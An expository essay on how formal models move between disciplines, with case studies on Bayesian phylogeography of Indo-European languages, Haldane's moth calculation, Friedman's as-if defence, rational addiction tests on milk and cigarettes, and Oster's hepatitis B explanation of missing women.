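In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin published a model of booms and slumps with equations of the same form. The employment rate replaces the prey, and labour's share of national income replaces the predators. High employment pushes up wages, higher wages cut into profits and investment, and employment then falls. The result about cycles has an obvious meaning here. The result about fishing also holds for these equations, but an economist has no use for it because nothing obvious in an economy removes the same fraction of both employment and the wage share. Humphreys doesn't regard this as a transfer of the equations, because Goodwin derived his own version from economic assumptions. Goodwin could still use existing knowledge of how to solve such equations.

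The certainty of a theorem covers only the uninterpreted mathematics. A mathematician can verify that the result about fishing follows from its assumptions without knowing anything about fish, but a marine biologist has to judge whether Adriatic predators really die off at a steady rate, as the result assumes.

A single formal network can represent journal articles that cite each other or people who meet during a day. Without a mapping from the network to what it represents, it predicts nothing about either, so Humphreys also concludes that all the empirical content of an application lies in the mapping.

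He also shows how researchers can check the reasons directly. In one popular model of network growth, each newcomer links to existing members with a probability proportional to the links they already have. An article with thirty citations is three times as likely to receive the next one as an article with ten. The result is a power law, a distribution in which a few members have an enormous number of links. In 2005 Sidney Redner tested the assumption on more than a million citations in *Physical Review* and found that it held for articles with up to a hundred citations. Others have applied the model to the World Wide Web without conclusive evidence that the Web grew in this way. A power law there would not be enough evidence, since other processes also produce one. Good predictions would not show how the network grew either, although economists often accept a false assumption if its predictions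 are good enough, which is known as the as-if defence.

### Why the same few equations turn up everywhere

In *Model templates*, Knuuttila and Loettgers (2023) explain and criticize Humphreys's earlier idea of a *computational template*, a piece of mathematics that scientists can solve and can detach from the theory it came from. Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, is too general to be one, because no one can solve it until the force is specified. For a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far it has stretched, the law becomes the equation of the harmonic oscillator. Physicists can solve that equation, and they also use it for pendulums and much else.

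Humphreys thought a small number of templates dominate the sciences mainly because they are tractable, meaning people can get answers out of them. This is a sensible reason to try a familiar template first. But it makes a template's wide use weaker evidence of its merit, since one that is easy to solve will also spread to subjects it fits badly.

Knuuttila and Loettgers object that tractability doesn't explain why a scientist picks one template for a given subject and not another. They propose the *model template*, which combines a mathematical structure with general concepts that suggest where to use it. One of their examples comes from spin glasses, which are alloys with disordered magnetism. Each atom's magnetic moment *S* is either +1 or −1, and the energy of the whole is

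*E* = −Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢ*S*ⱼ.

Two moments have lower energy when they point the same way if *J* is positive, and when they point opposite ways if *J* is negative. Among any three moments, at least two must point the same way, so if *J* is negative for every pair, at least one pair cannot be in its lower-energy arrangement. Physicists call this frustration. A large alloy with many such conflicts has a huge number of states from which any small change raises the energy.

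John Hopfield used the same mathematics to model memory. He replaced the magnetic moments with neurons that are either active or not, and each low-energy state represented a stored pattern. The physicists' idea that many interacting parts can produce a collective result had suggested that the equation might suit a brain.

The two accounts are compatible. Shared concepts may explain why a scientist tries a template, and Humphreys's conditions determine whether the choice was good. But an attractive concept can make a model seem to explain something before anyone has checked it. Network scientists once claimed that power laws govern everything from food webs to cells. Knuuttila and Loettgers advise taking this "with a grain of salt", because researchers usually see only part of a network and power laws are hard to identify in real data.

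### Migration and imperialism

Bradley and Thébault (2019), in *Models on the Move*, distinguish two ways a model can enter another discipline. In *imperialism*, the modeller extends the original representation to new cases. Geographical economists, for example, explain why cities form by supposing that firms weigh transport costs against competition for workers. These are the same profit-seeking firms as in the rest of economics. In *migration*, what the model represents changes radically.

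Their example of migration is a physicists' model of wealth that began as a model of gases. Molecules that collide and exchange energy become people who meet and exchange money. In each encounter two people pool what they have and divide it at random. If they bring $30 and $70 and the random fraction is 0.2, they leave with $20 and $80. After many encounters the number of people with an amount *m* is proportional to

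*e*^(−*m*/*T*),

where *T*, the temperature in the gas model, is now the average amount of money per person. The curve fits roughly the poorest 80 to 90 percent of real wealth distributions.

The gas model assumes that molecules collide only in pairs. Physicists can justify this because three-way collisions are rare at the densities they usually study. A population of traders has no density in that sense, so this justification doesn't apply to trade. Bradley and Thébault suggest that one might instead justify the assumption by breaking a complicated deal into a series of two-person exchanges. They call providing such new reasons *re-sanctioning*, and think that anyone who imports a model has a duty to attempt it and that sceptics in the receiving discipline should reserve judgement until someone has tried. They also want the two sides to talk, since each tends to lack half of the relevant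 knowledge. Even the fiercest economic critics of the wealth model overlooked the assumption about pairs, probably because mainstream economists make it too.

For Bradley and Thébault, whether a model's move to a new field counts as migration or imperialism depends on what the modellers believe. It is imperialism if they justify the model by saying that both fields contain the same kind of thing. They should then aim for what Mäki calls ontological unification, which means showing that the same causes are at work in both. A migrating model needs no such similarity. Modellers can think that similar equations might describe people and molecules without thinking that people are like molecules.

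By this standard Becker's work on fertility was imperialism, since he treated parents as the same kind of choosers as people who buy cars. That similarity makes his assumptions more plausible at the outset than the physicists', but it also makes it easier to overlook a missing reason for applying them to the new subject. Everyone can see that the density of a gas is not evidence about traders, but it is easy to treat evidence about car buyers as evidence about parents, because both are people with budgets. Duesenberry and Okun objected to this when they argued that parents have much less choice about spending on a child than buyers have about a car.

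### Languages as viruses

One tool's move between fields has been tested for more than a decade. Hindi, Irish, Russian and hundreds of other Indo-European languages descend from one unwritten ancestor, and scholars have long disagreed about where and when people spoke it. The steppe hypothesis holds that herders carried it from the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian seas, while the Anatolian hypothesis holds that early farmers spread it from what is now Turkey. According to Heggarty and colleagues in *Language trees with sampled ancestors support a hybrid model for the origin* (2023), the spread must have begun no more than 6,500 years ago under the steppe hypothesis and about 8,500 to 9,500 years ago under the Anatolian one.

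In 2012 Remco Bouckaert and colleagues tried to settle the question with a model from the study of epidemics. Lemey, Rambaut and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian Phylogeography Finds Its Roots*, had designed it to trace how viruses spread, and had used it on bird flu and on rabies in Africa. The mathematics describes a branching tree along which features change at random and locations drift at random. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability of each possible tree:

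P(tree | data) = P(data | tree) × P(tree) ÷ P(data).

There are far too many trees to check one by one, so a computer draws a sample in which the more probable trees appear more often. This method has been applied to languages.

| In the mathematics | For viruses | For languages |
|---|---|---|
| Tip of the tree | Virus sample | Language |
| Feature that changes | Unit of genetic sequence | Set of related words, such as *night*, *nuit* and *Nacht* |
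| Change | Substitution of one unit for another | Gain or loss of such a word |
| Location | Where the sample was found | Where people speak or spoke the language |
| Root | Origin of the outbreak | Ancestral language and its homeland |

A simplified example with invented figures shows how shared vocabulary can be used to date a language split. Suppose every language keeps 80 percent of its basic vocabulary per thousand years. Two languages that separated two thousand years ago have gone through four thousand years of change between them, so they should still share 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, of that vocabulary. A linguist who finds 41 percent can work backwards to the date. The real models allow the rate to vary between branches.

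Bouckaert's team entered basic vocabulary and locations for 103 ancient and modern languages into their model. The results strongly supported an origin in Anatolia. As a check, they applied the model to the Romance languages, and it correctly placed their origin in Rome.

The linguists mostly questioned the reasons for applying the method to words. Biochemistry explains why random substitution is a fair description of genetic change, but that explanation doesn't extend to words. Paul Heggarty, a historical linguist whom Bradley and Thébault quote, wrote that contacts between societies and the fates of their speakers shape how languages diverge. He also considered sounds and word structure a more reliable guide to ancestry than shared vocabulary. Borrowing is a particular problem, because English has many French words but is not descended from French. Bouckaert's team removed known borrowings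 and showed in simulations that the method remained reliable as long as borrowing was not too common. This satisfied Heggarty, and Bradley and Thébault present it as an arguably successful re-sanctioning.

But borrowing is sometimes very common. The Roma left India around a thousand years ago and adopted many foreign words on the way. According to Book and Sword's *Linguistics B(h)at Signal*, linguists pointed out that such methods therefore date Romani's split from its Indian relatives much too early.

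Locating Rome correctly was also a weaker test than it looks. Latin spread outwards from Rome, but people there went on speaking it, and their descendants speak Italian. If all the speakers of a language had left their homeland, none of its living descendants would be spoken there, and a model in which languages drift at random would tend to put the origin somewhere among the descendants' present locations. Neureiter, Ranacher and colleagues (2021), in *Can Bayesian phylogeography reconstruct migrations and expansions in linguistic evolution?*, simulated both expansions and migrations and found that these methods fail to reconstruct migrations. If Indo-European speakers mostly migrated, the model could have located Rome correctly and still got the Indo-European homeland wrong.

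### What to do with Latin

The date depended on how the model treated ancient languages. In 2015 Will Chang and colleagues required languages such as Latin to be the direct ancestors of their known descendants. Earlier models allowed Latin to be an extinct cousin of Italian. *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages* gives the age of the family as about 7,500 years on Bouckaert's analysis and about 6,000 on Chang's. Only the younger date is late enough to fit the steppe hypothesis.

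A decision about Latin can change the estimated dates of events thousands of years earlier because the model uses languages of known age to estimate how fast vocabulary changes. Suppose people spoke Latin two thousand years ago. If Italian descends from it, the differences between them took two thousand years to build up. If the two are cousins whose common ancestor was spoken five hundred years before Latin, the same differences took three thousand years, five hundred on the Latin side and twenty-five hundred on the Italian side. The estimated rate of change is then a third lower, and another language family dated at that rate would appear to be 9,000 years old when it was really 6,000. These figures are invented and exaggerate the effect, since the models combine evidence from many languages, but they show its direction.

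Chang's choice seems right for Latin, but it can be disputed, because Italian descends from the Latin that people spoke in the street, which may have differed from the Latin that survives in books. In 2023, Heggarty and colleagues instead used their model to infer whether each ancient written language was an ancestor. According to the summary in *New language tree model suggests hybrid origin for Indo-European languages* (2023), they thought assuming direct descent had hampered earlier work. In their result, which matched neither of the old hypotheses, the family began to divide about 8,100 years ago just south of the Caucasus, and one branch later reached the steppe and spread from there into Europe.

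This "hybrid" account has had a mixed reception. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, reanalysed the same data with a model in which languages can change in bursts when they split. They estimated that 24 percent of all change happened in these bursts. Their date for the root was 7,790 years ago, close to the 7,620 they got without bursts, and they took this as support for the hybrid account. But the model's 95 percent range, 5,940 to 9,750 years, includes dates that would suit the steppe hypothesis and others that would suit the Anatolian one. The agreement between the two estimates shows that bursts make little difference to the date, but it is not independent evidence for the date, since both estimates came from the same words.

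The 2023 study's database covers 170 basic meanings in 160 languages, according to *The Indo-European Cognate Relationships dataset*. Its compilers blame some of the conflicting results on patchy coverage and poor coding in older databases. But Alexei Kassian and George Starostin argue, in an abstract reprinted by Dispatches from Turtle Island (2025), that the new database may have too few meanings to guarantee a reliable tree for so many languages. They would compare fewer languages, perhaps by using reconstructed ancestors in place of whole groups of descendants.

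Evidence from outside these models has tended to favour the steppe, at least for most of the family. Superinteressante's *DNA de 435 ossadas revela elo perdido na história das línguas indo-europeias* reports on a study of DNA from 435 ancient skeletons. The study found that Indo-European speakers from India to Portugal share ancestry from a people who lived between the Caucasus and the lower Volga. Some of these people settled in Anatolia, where their language may have given rise to Hittite, while others became the steppe herders who spread into Europe. *Phonological distances for linguistic typology and the origin of Indo-European languages* (2026) used the sounds of 39 languages instead of a family tree based on shared words, and placed the homeland mostly north of the Black Sea.

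Neither result is decisive, and the question remains open in 2026. Using genes as evidence about language requires a mapping of its own, because people who move usually take their language with them, but people can also adopt a new language from a few powerful neighbours. The linguist Guus Kroonen went too far when he told reporters that nothing at all about language can be learned from genes. The answer that Bouckaert's team gave so confidently in 2012 has lost support, and Bouckaert himself now supports the hybrid account. The critics did not need to find a mistake in Bayes's theorem, since the date moved by some 1,500 years when researchers changed their minds about Latin and languages like it.

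### Haldane's defence of the beanbag

The best case for formalization, and against concluding that linguists should have kept to words, comes from a similar argument among biologists half a century earlier. In 1959 the zoologist Ernst Mayr complained that mathematical geneticists treated evolution as a matter of adding beans to a bag and taking others out. Real genes affect one another, so the value of any one gene depends on the rest. He asked what the mathematical school had contributed. J. B. S. Haldane, one of its founders, answered in 1964 with *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics*. He argued that verbal reasoning about evolution is unreliable without mathematics, because an argument can sound convincing and still contain an error that algebra would expose.

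A calculation that Haldane had published in 1924 shows what he meant. Around Manchester, the dark form of the peppered moth rose from about 1 percent to about 99 percent of the population in roughly fifty years, with one generation a year. The verbal explanation, that soot had darkened the trees and dark moths were harder for birds to see, didn't include how large the advantage had to be. Many biologists assumed that natural selection worked through very slight advantages.

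In a simplified version, each moth inherits its colour from one parent, and dark moths leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as light ones. The ratio of dark to light then grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each year. It went from 1/99 to 99, which is a 9,801-fold increase, so

(1 + *s*)⁵⁰ = 9,801, which gives *s* ≈ 0.20.

An advantage of 1 percent would have taken more than nine hundred years to produce the change. Haldane's own calculation allowed for inheritance from two parents, in which dark moths can carry a hidden gene for lightness that selection is slow to remove. He concluded that dark moths must have left about 50 percent more offspring than light ones. Anyone who had explained the change by a slight advantage was therefore badly wrong, and restating the explanation more carefully would not have revealed the error. In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell released moths in polluted woods and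 found that the dark ones did survive much better.

Haldane agreed with Mayr that such equations do not explain how genes interact. Algebra can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, or that it follows only if some quantity is surprisingly large, but someone still has to do fieldwork to find out whether the premises are true. The work on Indo-European benefited from formalization in the same way. Because Bouckaert's team had put their assumptions into a program, Chang's team could change how the program treated Latin and see how far the estimated date moved, which they could not have done with a linguist's impression that Hittite looks very old.

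## When unrealistic assumptions matter

Haldane left it to fieldworkers to find out whether a model's premises are true. Economists who rely on the as-if defence think this check is often unnecessary, and they usually cite Milton Friedman. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that one should judge a theory by whether it predicts well enough for its purpose. His best-known example is an expert billiard player. One can predict the player's shots by supposing that he plays as if he knew the relevant formulas and worked out every angle in his head, even though nobody believes that he does.

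Friedman's best argument is that every useful model leaves things out. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes, which nobody wants. A critic therefore has to show that an omission matters, not just that the model is unrealistic, and Friedman thought the way to test this was to check whether the model's predictions fail. He wrote that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because a significant theory explains a lot with a little. He added that unrealistic assumptions do not make a theory significant.

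Scholars dispute how far Friedman meant to go. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki finds several inconsistent positions in the essay, from which readers have put together quite different doctrines. The billiard example supports a modest doctrine. Friedman expected the as-if hypothesis to work because a player who could not get roughly the right results would not be an expert. This reason applies only to experts. Calculating the geometry would not reliably predict a beginner's shots, even though she plays on the same table under the same laws of physics.

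### The ball and the feather

The philosopher Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, answered that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption:

- A *negligibility assumption* states that some factor has little effect on the phenomenon under study.
- A *domain assumption* states where the theory applies.
- A *heuristic assumption* simplifies an early stage of the work, and the theorist means to relax it later.

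Falling bodies, another of Friedman's examples, show the difference. In a vacuum, anything dropped from 20 metres reaches the ground in √(2 × 20 ÷ 9.8), or about 2 seconds. A physicist who uses this formula for a steel ball dropped from a roof is ignoring the air. There is air, but she is relying only on the claim that it makes hardly any difference, which is true. If she drops a feather instead, the formula still gives 2 seconds, but the feather takes much longer. To keep the formula, she can either say that it applies only in a vacuum, which makes the absence of air a domain assumption, or treat the vacuum as a first step and add air resistance afterwards, which makes the assumption heuristic.

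Friedman's remark about significant theories is reasonable for negligibility assumptions, since a theory that can safely ignore many things is powerful. It is wrong for domain assumptions, because a theory does not cover the cases where its domain assumptions are false. The less realistic those assumptions are, the less the theory explains. A false heuristic assumption is harmless if somebody later relaxes it, but often nobody does.

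The physicist could easily miss the change because the formula is the same for the feather and the ball. Economists can miss a similar change when they apply a formal tool to a new subject. Suppose an economist wants to know how much less coffee people will buy after a frost in Brazil raises the price. She can assume that coffee drinkers make consistent plans and keep to them. Some do not, but their lapses will hardly affect her forecast. If she then studies heroin use, whether people keep to their plans is a large part of what she has to explain. By making the same assumption again, she restricts her theory to addicts who plan consistently, perhaps without noticing. In terms of the four steps of a transfer, she has kept the mathematics, but her reasons for thinking it applies no longer hold.

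Friedman's reason for modeling expert billiard players as if they calculated their shots does not apply to addicts either. A player who keeps missing does not remain an expert for long, but an addict who plans badly is still an addict, and may well be more likely to stay one.

### A smoker with a plan

Economists have applied the assumption of rationality to heroin addiction. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, admitted that addiction seems to be "the antithesis of rational behavior", but claimed that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts have stable preferences and look ahead when they choose. They did not want a separate theory of addiction because people also get addicted to work, food, television and religion, so the theory of rational choice would no longer cover a great deal of behaviour.

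In their model, a person's utility at any moment depends on how much she consumes of the addictive good, *c*, how much she consumes of everything else, *y*, and a stock *S* that sums up her past consumption of the addictive good. The stock grows when she consumes and wears off at a rate *δ*:

d*S*/d*t* = *c* − *δS*.

She chooses her whole future path of *c* and *y* to maximize her lifetime utility within her lifetime budget, giving less weight to later years.

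For a harmful good such as cigarettes, a larger stock makes the smoker worse off, because past smoking damages her health and the same number of cigarettes satisfies her less. It also increases her appetite, meaning that one more cigarette is worth more to her. A smoker who plans ahead weighs this appetite against the full price of a cigarette, which is the shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do her later. Both the appetite and the full price rise as her stock grows. Becker and Murphy call her potentially addicted if the appetite rises by more, so that smoking more today leads her to smoke more in the future. By this definition people can also be addicted to jogging, which the model treats as a beneficial addiction because the stock makes them better off.

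If the appetite is strong enough, small differences grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's best plan each year is to multiply the previous year's daily cigarettes by 1.2 and subtract 2. Someone who smokes 10 a day will stay at 10. Someone who starts at 11 will rise to 11.2, then 11.4, and so on, while someone who starts at 9 will fall to 8.8, then 8.6, and eventually quit. Becker and Murphy use thresholds like this to explain why relatively few people smoke only a little. A period of stress can also push someone over the threshold, and they suggest that this happened to some American soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam and stayed addicted at home. With some further assumptions, the model implies that strong addictions end abruptly, as when people go "cold turkey".

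Becker and Murphy's model of addiction yields many results, some of them surprising. One objection is that it seems to imply that addicts are happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy answered that people often become addicted because something, such as a divorce, has made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still without the drug. This answer is consistent, but it assumes that the drug helps, which an addict who wishes she had never started might dispute.

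Becker and Murphy also offered evidence that smokers look ahead. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking damages health, and eleven years later cigarette consumption per person was 34 percent lower, according to an estimate they cite. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third in the same period, although the harm would come decades later. Becker and Murphy thought this "blatantly contradicts" the view that most smokers ignore the future. It does count against that view, but it is weak evidence that smokers follow a consistent plan, because a report on lung cancer can also frighten people who often break their plans.

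Becker and Murphy also conceded that their concept of rationality is weak. It allows a person to discount the future so heavily that she ignores it altogether, and we can predict little about her behavior by calling her rational. They therefore proposed a sharper test. If a smoker looks ahead, news that cigarettes will cost more next year should make her smoke less now, because she expects to smoke less later and has less reason to build up the appetite.

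### How to look for foresight in sales figures

Most researchers tested the theory with an equation that one can derive from a simple version of the model. Suppose the effects of smoking last only a year. A smoker who smoked *s* last year and smokes *c* this year gets a utility from smoking of

*ac* − ½*bc*² + *gsc* − *hs*.

Here *a* is her basic liking for cigarettes, *b* is how quickly she has had enough, *g* is the appetite that last year's smoking gives her, and *h* is the harm it does. She pays a price *p* for each cigarette, measured on the same scale, and gives next year a weight of *β*. One more cigarette this year is worth *a* − *bc*ₜ + *gc*ₜ₋₁ − *p*ₜ to her now. Next year it will add to her appetite and harm her, which is worth *β*(*gc*ₜ₊₁ − *h*). If her plan is the best available, the two sum to zero, since otherwise she could do better by smoking a little more or a little less.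 Rearranging gives

*c*ₜ = (*a* − *βh*)/*b* + (*g*/*b*)*c*ₜ₋₁ + (*βg*/*b*)*c*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ/*b*.

So a smoker's consumption this year depends on her consumption last year, her consumption next year and the price. Next year's consumption matters through her plans. If she expects to smoke heavily next year, smoking now will make those cigarettes more enjoyable, so she smokes more now.

The coefficient on next year's consumption is *βg*/*b*, where *β* is the weight that smokers give to next year. A smoker who never thinks ahead has a *β* of zero, so the term disappears. She may still have a strong habit, which would appear in the coefficient on last year's consumption. Economists therefore read a positive coefficient on next year's consumption as confirmation that smokers look ahead. They could also divide it by the coefficient on last year's consumption to get *β*. *Resolving the Milk Addiction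 Paradox* (Dragone and Raggi, 2021) describes a version of this equation as the standard one in the field.

Smoking this year affects smoking next year, so the two would be correlated even if smokers didn't plan ahead. Researchers therefore tended to replace actual consumption in the neighbouring years with the amount predicted from past and future prices. This works if prices change for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a new tax.

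### Milk

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same test to milk, eggs and oranges, which nobody considers addictive, and to cigarettes. They used yearly national figures from Canada, starting in the 1960s, for the price and consumption per person of each good. All three foods appeared to be rationally addictive. *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (2020), an earlier version of Dragone and Raggi's paper, describes milk in these results as "even more addictive than cigarettes".

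Auld and Grootendorst attributed the result for Canadian milk to serial correlation, which means that each year's figure tends to be close to the previous one. Suppose milk consumption falls slowly because the population is ageing, from 100 litres a person to 98 and then 96. The middle figure is the average of the other two. An economist who fits an equation to such data will find that both past and future consumption appear to explain present consumption, even though no one has planned ahead.

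The same happens when consumption has no trend but shocks to it fade slowly. Suppose 90 percent of any departure from the average carries over into the next year, and chance adds the rest. The best estimate of one year's departure from its two neighbours is then

0.9 ÷ (1 + 0.9²) ≈ 0.497

times each of them. An economist who took these numbers as estimates of the addiction equation would find a strong habit. Dividing one coefficient by the other, she would also find a *β* of 1, and conclude that milk drinkers care about next year exactly as much as about this one.

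Replacing consumption with the values that prices predict was supposed to prevent false signs of foresight. Auld and Grootendorst tested this by simulating consumers who responded only to the current price, so any sign of foresight had to be false. The method was still likely to find foresight if consumption had strong serial correlation, or if demand caused even a small part of the variation in prices. For example, when people go off a product, shops may cut its price, and next year's price then partly reflects a change in taste. False positives were also likely when the test used more price variables than necessary, or when it imposed some of the restrictions that researchers commonly placed on the estimates. Auld and Grootendorst concluded that yearly sales data will often be insufficient to distinguish rational addiction from serial correlation.

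Dragone and Raggi think the theory can still be tested on such data. They point out that the usual equation only relates neighbouring years, and that infinitely many paths of consumption satisfy it, nearly all of which eventually explode. They worked out the one path that a planner would choose and tested that instead. Their version contains next year's price but not next year's consumption, so slow changes in taste are less likely to be mistaken for foresight. In their simulations, the test detected foresight when they had included it and not otherwise. They then applied the test to the same Canadian data. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets for next year's price.

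| Good | Last year's consumption | This year's price | Next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.093 | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 | −0.478 | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 | −0.087 | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 | −0.634 | 0.136 (0.120) |

Consumption of all four goods is strongly linked to last year's consumption, but the coefficient on next year's price is clearly different from zero only for cigarettes. Dragone and Raggi conclude that, of the four, only smoking fits the theory.

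The result for milk is closer than their verdict suggests. Its coefficient is about 1.7 standard errors from zero, and researchers usually require about 2. Dragone and Raggi count a coefficient of either sign as evidence of foresight, because people may stock up before a price rise, so milk would have passed again with a slightly more precise estimate. The sign is a better reason to reject it. Becker and Murphy predicted that people would consume less of an addictive good before its price rises, but the estimate for milk, taken literally, means that Canadians buy extra milk a year before a price rise.

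The result for cigarettes is better evidence than a positive coefficient from the old test, because the theory could have failed the new test, as it did for the other goods. But the result is based on a few decades of annual data from one country.

### Taxes announced in advance

The defenders' best evidence does not depend on either equation. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi first showed that earlier findings about future prices were "very fragile". They then examined monthly data from American states that had passed cigarette tax increases that had not yet taken effect, when smokers could know that cigarettes were about to cost more. They found strong evidence that consumption fell when such an increase had been announced.

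A slow decline in smoking would not by itself produce a fall at that particular time. States may be more likely to raise the tax when smoking is already becoming unpopular, which could account for some of the effect. But this test is much closer to the one Becker and Murphy had proposed, and a theory in which smokers never look ahead would not have predicted the result.

Some smokers seem to look ahead more than others. Chaloupka's *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) estimated the demand for cigarettes separately by age and education, and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically. This fits Becker and Murphy's view that people differ in how heavily they discount the future, but fits less well with their use of young men's behavior as persuasive evidence of foresight.

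Becker and Murphy also assumed that a smoker, as well as having foresight, carries out her plan unless something new happens. A smoker who gives everything later than today half its weight may not do so, even if she has foresight. If a cigarette gives her pleasure worth 6 at once and harm worth 10 a year later, she will plan to quit next January, because both the pleasure and the harm are still in the future and she compares 3 with 5. When January comes, the pleasure is immediate and counts for 6, while the harm still counts for 5, so she smokes.

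This smoker can anticipate a tax as well as anyone. If she expects to smoke less once it arrives, she too has less reason to keep up the habit now. Gruber and Köszegi modeled such smokers, and Dragone and Raggi explain that the model's solution has the same mathematical form as Becker and Murphy's. The response to an announced tax therefore does not sharply distinguish the two kinds of smoker.

Because of this difference, two economists who agree about cigarette sales could still recommend different taxes. If smokers carry out consistent plans, the government has no reason to protect them from themselves, and a cigarette tax should reflect only the harm smoking does to others. If they keep breaking their resolutions, a higher tax could help them stick to those resolutions.

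The as-if defence can't settle this disagreement. Under it, a finance ministry can use Becker and Murphy's model to forecast revenue if the forecasts are good. But the conclusion that smokers need no protection depends on whether they really have consistent plans. Good forecasts of sales don't show that they do, just as predicting a billiard player's shots as if he knew trigonometry doesn't show that he knows it.

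### What researchers on the theory believed

Ole Rogeberg, a Norwegian economist, thinks economists have often made this kind of mistake about addiction. In a blog post quoted in Washington Monthly's *Just making things up* (2011), he described a puzzling gap between sophisticated work and "almost incompetently argued claims about the real world". Rogeberg and Melberg (2011), in *Acceptance of unsupported claims about reality*, distinguish four types of claim that economists make, each of which needs its own evidence. Applied to smoking, they are roughly these:

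- *Pure theory:* a person with a consistent plan could behave like an addict. A proof is enough to establish this, and Becker and Murphy supplied one.
- *Statistical prediction:* smoking will fall when people expect higher prices. Sales data can support this, if the test is a good one.
- *Causes:* people actually smoke because they are carrying out such a plan. For this one needs evidence about how smokers decide.
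- *Welfare:* a tax that makes smokers cut down leaves them worse off, apart from any benefit to others. For this one also needs to know what is good for them.

Rogeberg and Melberg found the claims about causes and welfare poorly supported. This criticism doesn't apply to the forecasts, and someone who accepts it can still admire the mathematics. They object that economists treat success with one type of claim as support for another.

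In *Rational addiction theory*, Melberg and Rogeberg (2010) surveyed academics who had published on the theory. A majority called the literature a success story that demonstrates the power of economic reasoning. They also believed the empirical evidence was weak, and they disagreed about what evidence would confirm the theory and what it implied for policy. Most of them still said the theory had valuable real-world implications.

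Researchers who had published on the theory had a low opinion of the evidence, which is telling because one might expect them to be generous. Their praise is harder to interpret. A researcher could sensibly call the theory a success because it showed that foresight and addiction are compatible, which few people would have guessed. But that is a success in pure theory and gives a health minister no reason to change a tax. Melberg and Rogeberg worried that policy makers would miss this distinction.

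The theory did well by Lazear's market test. Rogeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, calls it a standard tool for economists who model addictive behaviour. But if many of the people who used it thought the evidence weak, an outsider can infer little from its popularity about whether it is true.

The milk study showed that economists had counted positive coefficients on future consumption as support for Becker and Murphy's model, when they would probably have found them for almost any product with slow-moving sales. They could have discovered this much earlier by trying the test on groceries. The study did not refute the model, because a faulty test can neither confirm nor refute a theory. Later evidence from announced taxes does support one of the model's assumptions, that many smokers look ahead. The model also assumes that people keep to their plans, which coffee drinkers could fail to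 do without making forecasts less accurate. To find out whether smokers keep to theirs, researchers would have to ask them in December what they plan to do in January, then check in February whether they did it.

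## What specialists know that a general tool leaves out

Clinicians who help people stop smoking hear about broken resolutions every January, but cigarette sales figures do not record what anyone had planned. Domain knowledge is what specialists know about a subject's data, institutions, mechanisms and earlier failed explanations. None of it comes with a formal tool. A researcher who brings the tool to a new subject mostly needs four kinds:

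- *Where the data come from.* Mexican statistics left out the sex of babies who died in their first few days. Most such babies are boys, so Mexico appeared to have fewer newborn boys than it really had.
- *How institutions work.* From the 1980s many Chinese provinces let rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl. Second children there came disproportionately from families without a son.
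- *Which explanations have already failed.* A demographer who hears that people have more children as they grow richer will remember that the same prediction failed for Malthus.
- *Which questions matter.* An economist might ask how to give every new doctor the best possible job. Two doctors who are married to each other will also ask whether the jobs are in the same city.

A newcomer can learn all of this, but first has to realize that it bears on the problem.

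### A virus and the missing women

Europe and the United States have about as many women as men. Around 1990 China had 1.07 men for every woman, India 1.08 and Pakistan 1.11. The economist Amartya Sen argued that more than 100 million women were "missing", mostly in Asia, because families and governments had treated them worse than men, so more of them had died. The demographer Ansley Coale put the number at 60 million.

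Oster (2005) proposed in *Hepatitis B and the Case of the Missing Women* that about half of Coale's missing women had never been conceived or born. Some people who catch hepatitis B, a liver virus, never clear it and become carriers, usually without symptoms during their childbearing years. Six medical studies had found that carriers had an unusually high proportion of sons. In total, families with a carrier parent had 355 sons and 248 daughters, while the other families had 2,083 sons and 2,043 daughters. In China, 10 to 15 percent of people were carriers.

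Oster brought economists' statistical tools to a question that demographers and medical researchers regarded as theirs. Like Becker on fertility, she looked for an explanation that didn't rely on tastes, in this case a taste for sons. Her work was not economics imperialism in Mäki's sense, though, because the explanation she proposed, a virus, is not an economic one.

Her calculation was simple. From the medical studies she estimated that carriers have 1.54 boys for each girl, and she took 1.048 as the figure for everyone else. About 11.24 percent of pregnant women in China were carriers, so she predicted a ratio at birth of

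0.1124 × 1.54 + 0.8876 × 1.048 ≈ 1.103.

(Strictly, one should average the proportions of boys and not the ratios, which gives about 1.094.) Coale had assumed 1.059 for every country.

A small change of this kind has a large effect on the number of missing women. If a country has *N* women and *a* men per woman, and one would expect *e* men per woman without discrimination, then

missing women = (*a*/*e* − 1) × *N*.

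Suppose a country has 549 million women and 1.066 men for each woman, roughly China's figures at the time. If we expect equal numbers of men and women, 36 million women are missing. If we expect 1.04 men per woman because more boys than girls are born, only 14 million are missing. Oster used Coale's assumptions about mortality and her own sex ratios at birth, and concluded that hepatitis B accounted for about 75 percent of China's missing women but less than 20 percent of India's. Across all the countries Coale had studied, the estimated number of missing women fell from 60 million to 32 million.

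Oster called the medical evidence suggestive but not conclusive. The samples were small, nobody knew how the virus could affect a baby's sex, and some of the data looked odd. On Kar Kar Island in Papua New Guinea, for instance, families without a carrier had 163 sons and 206 daughters. She therefore looked for further evidence using "methodologies that will be familiar to economists".

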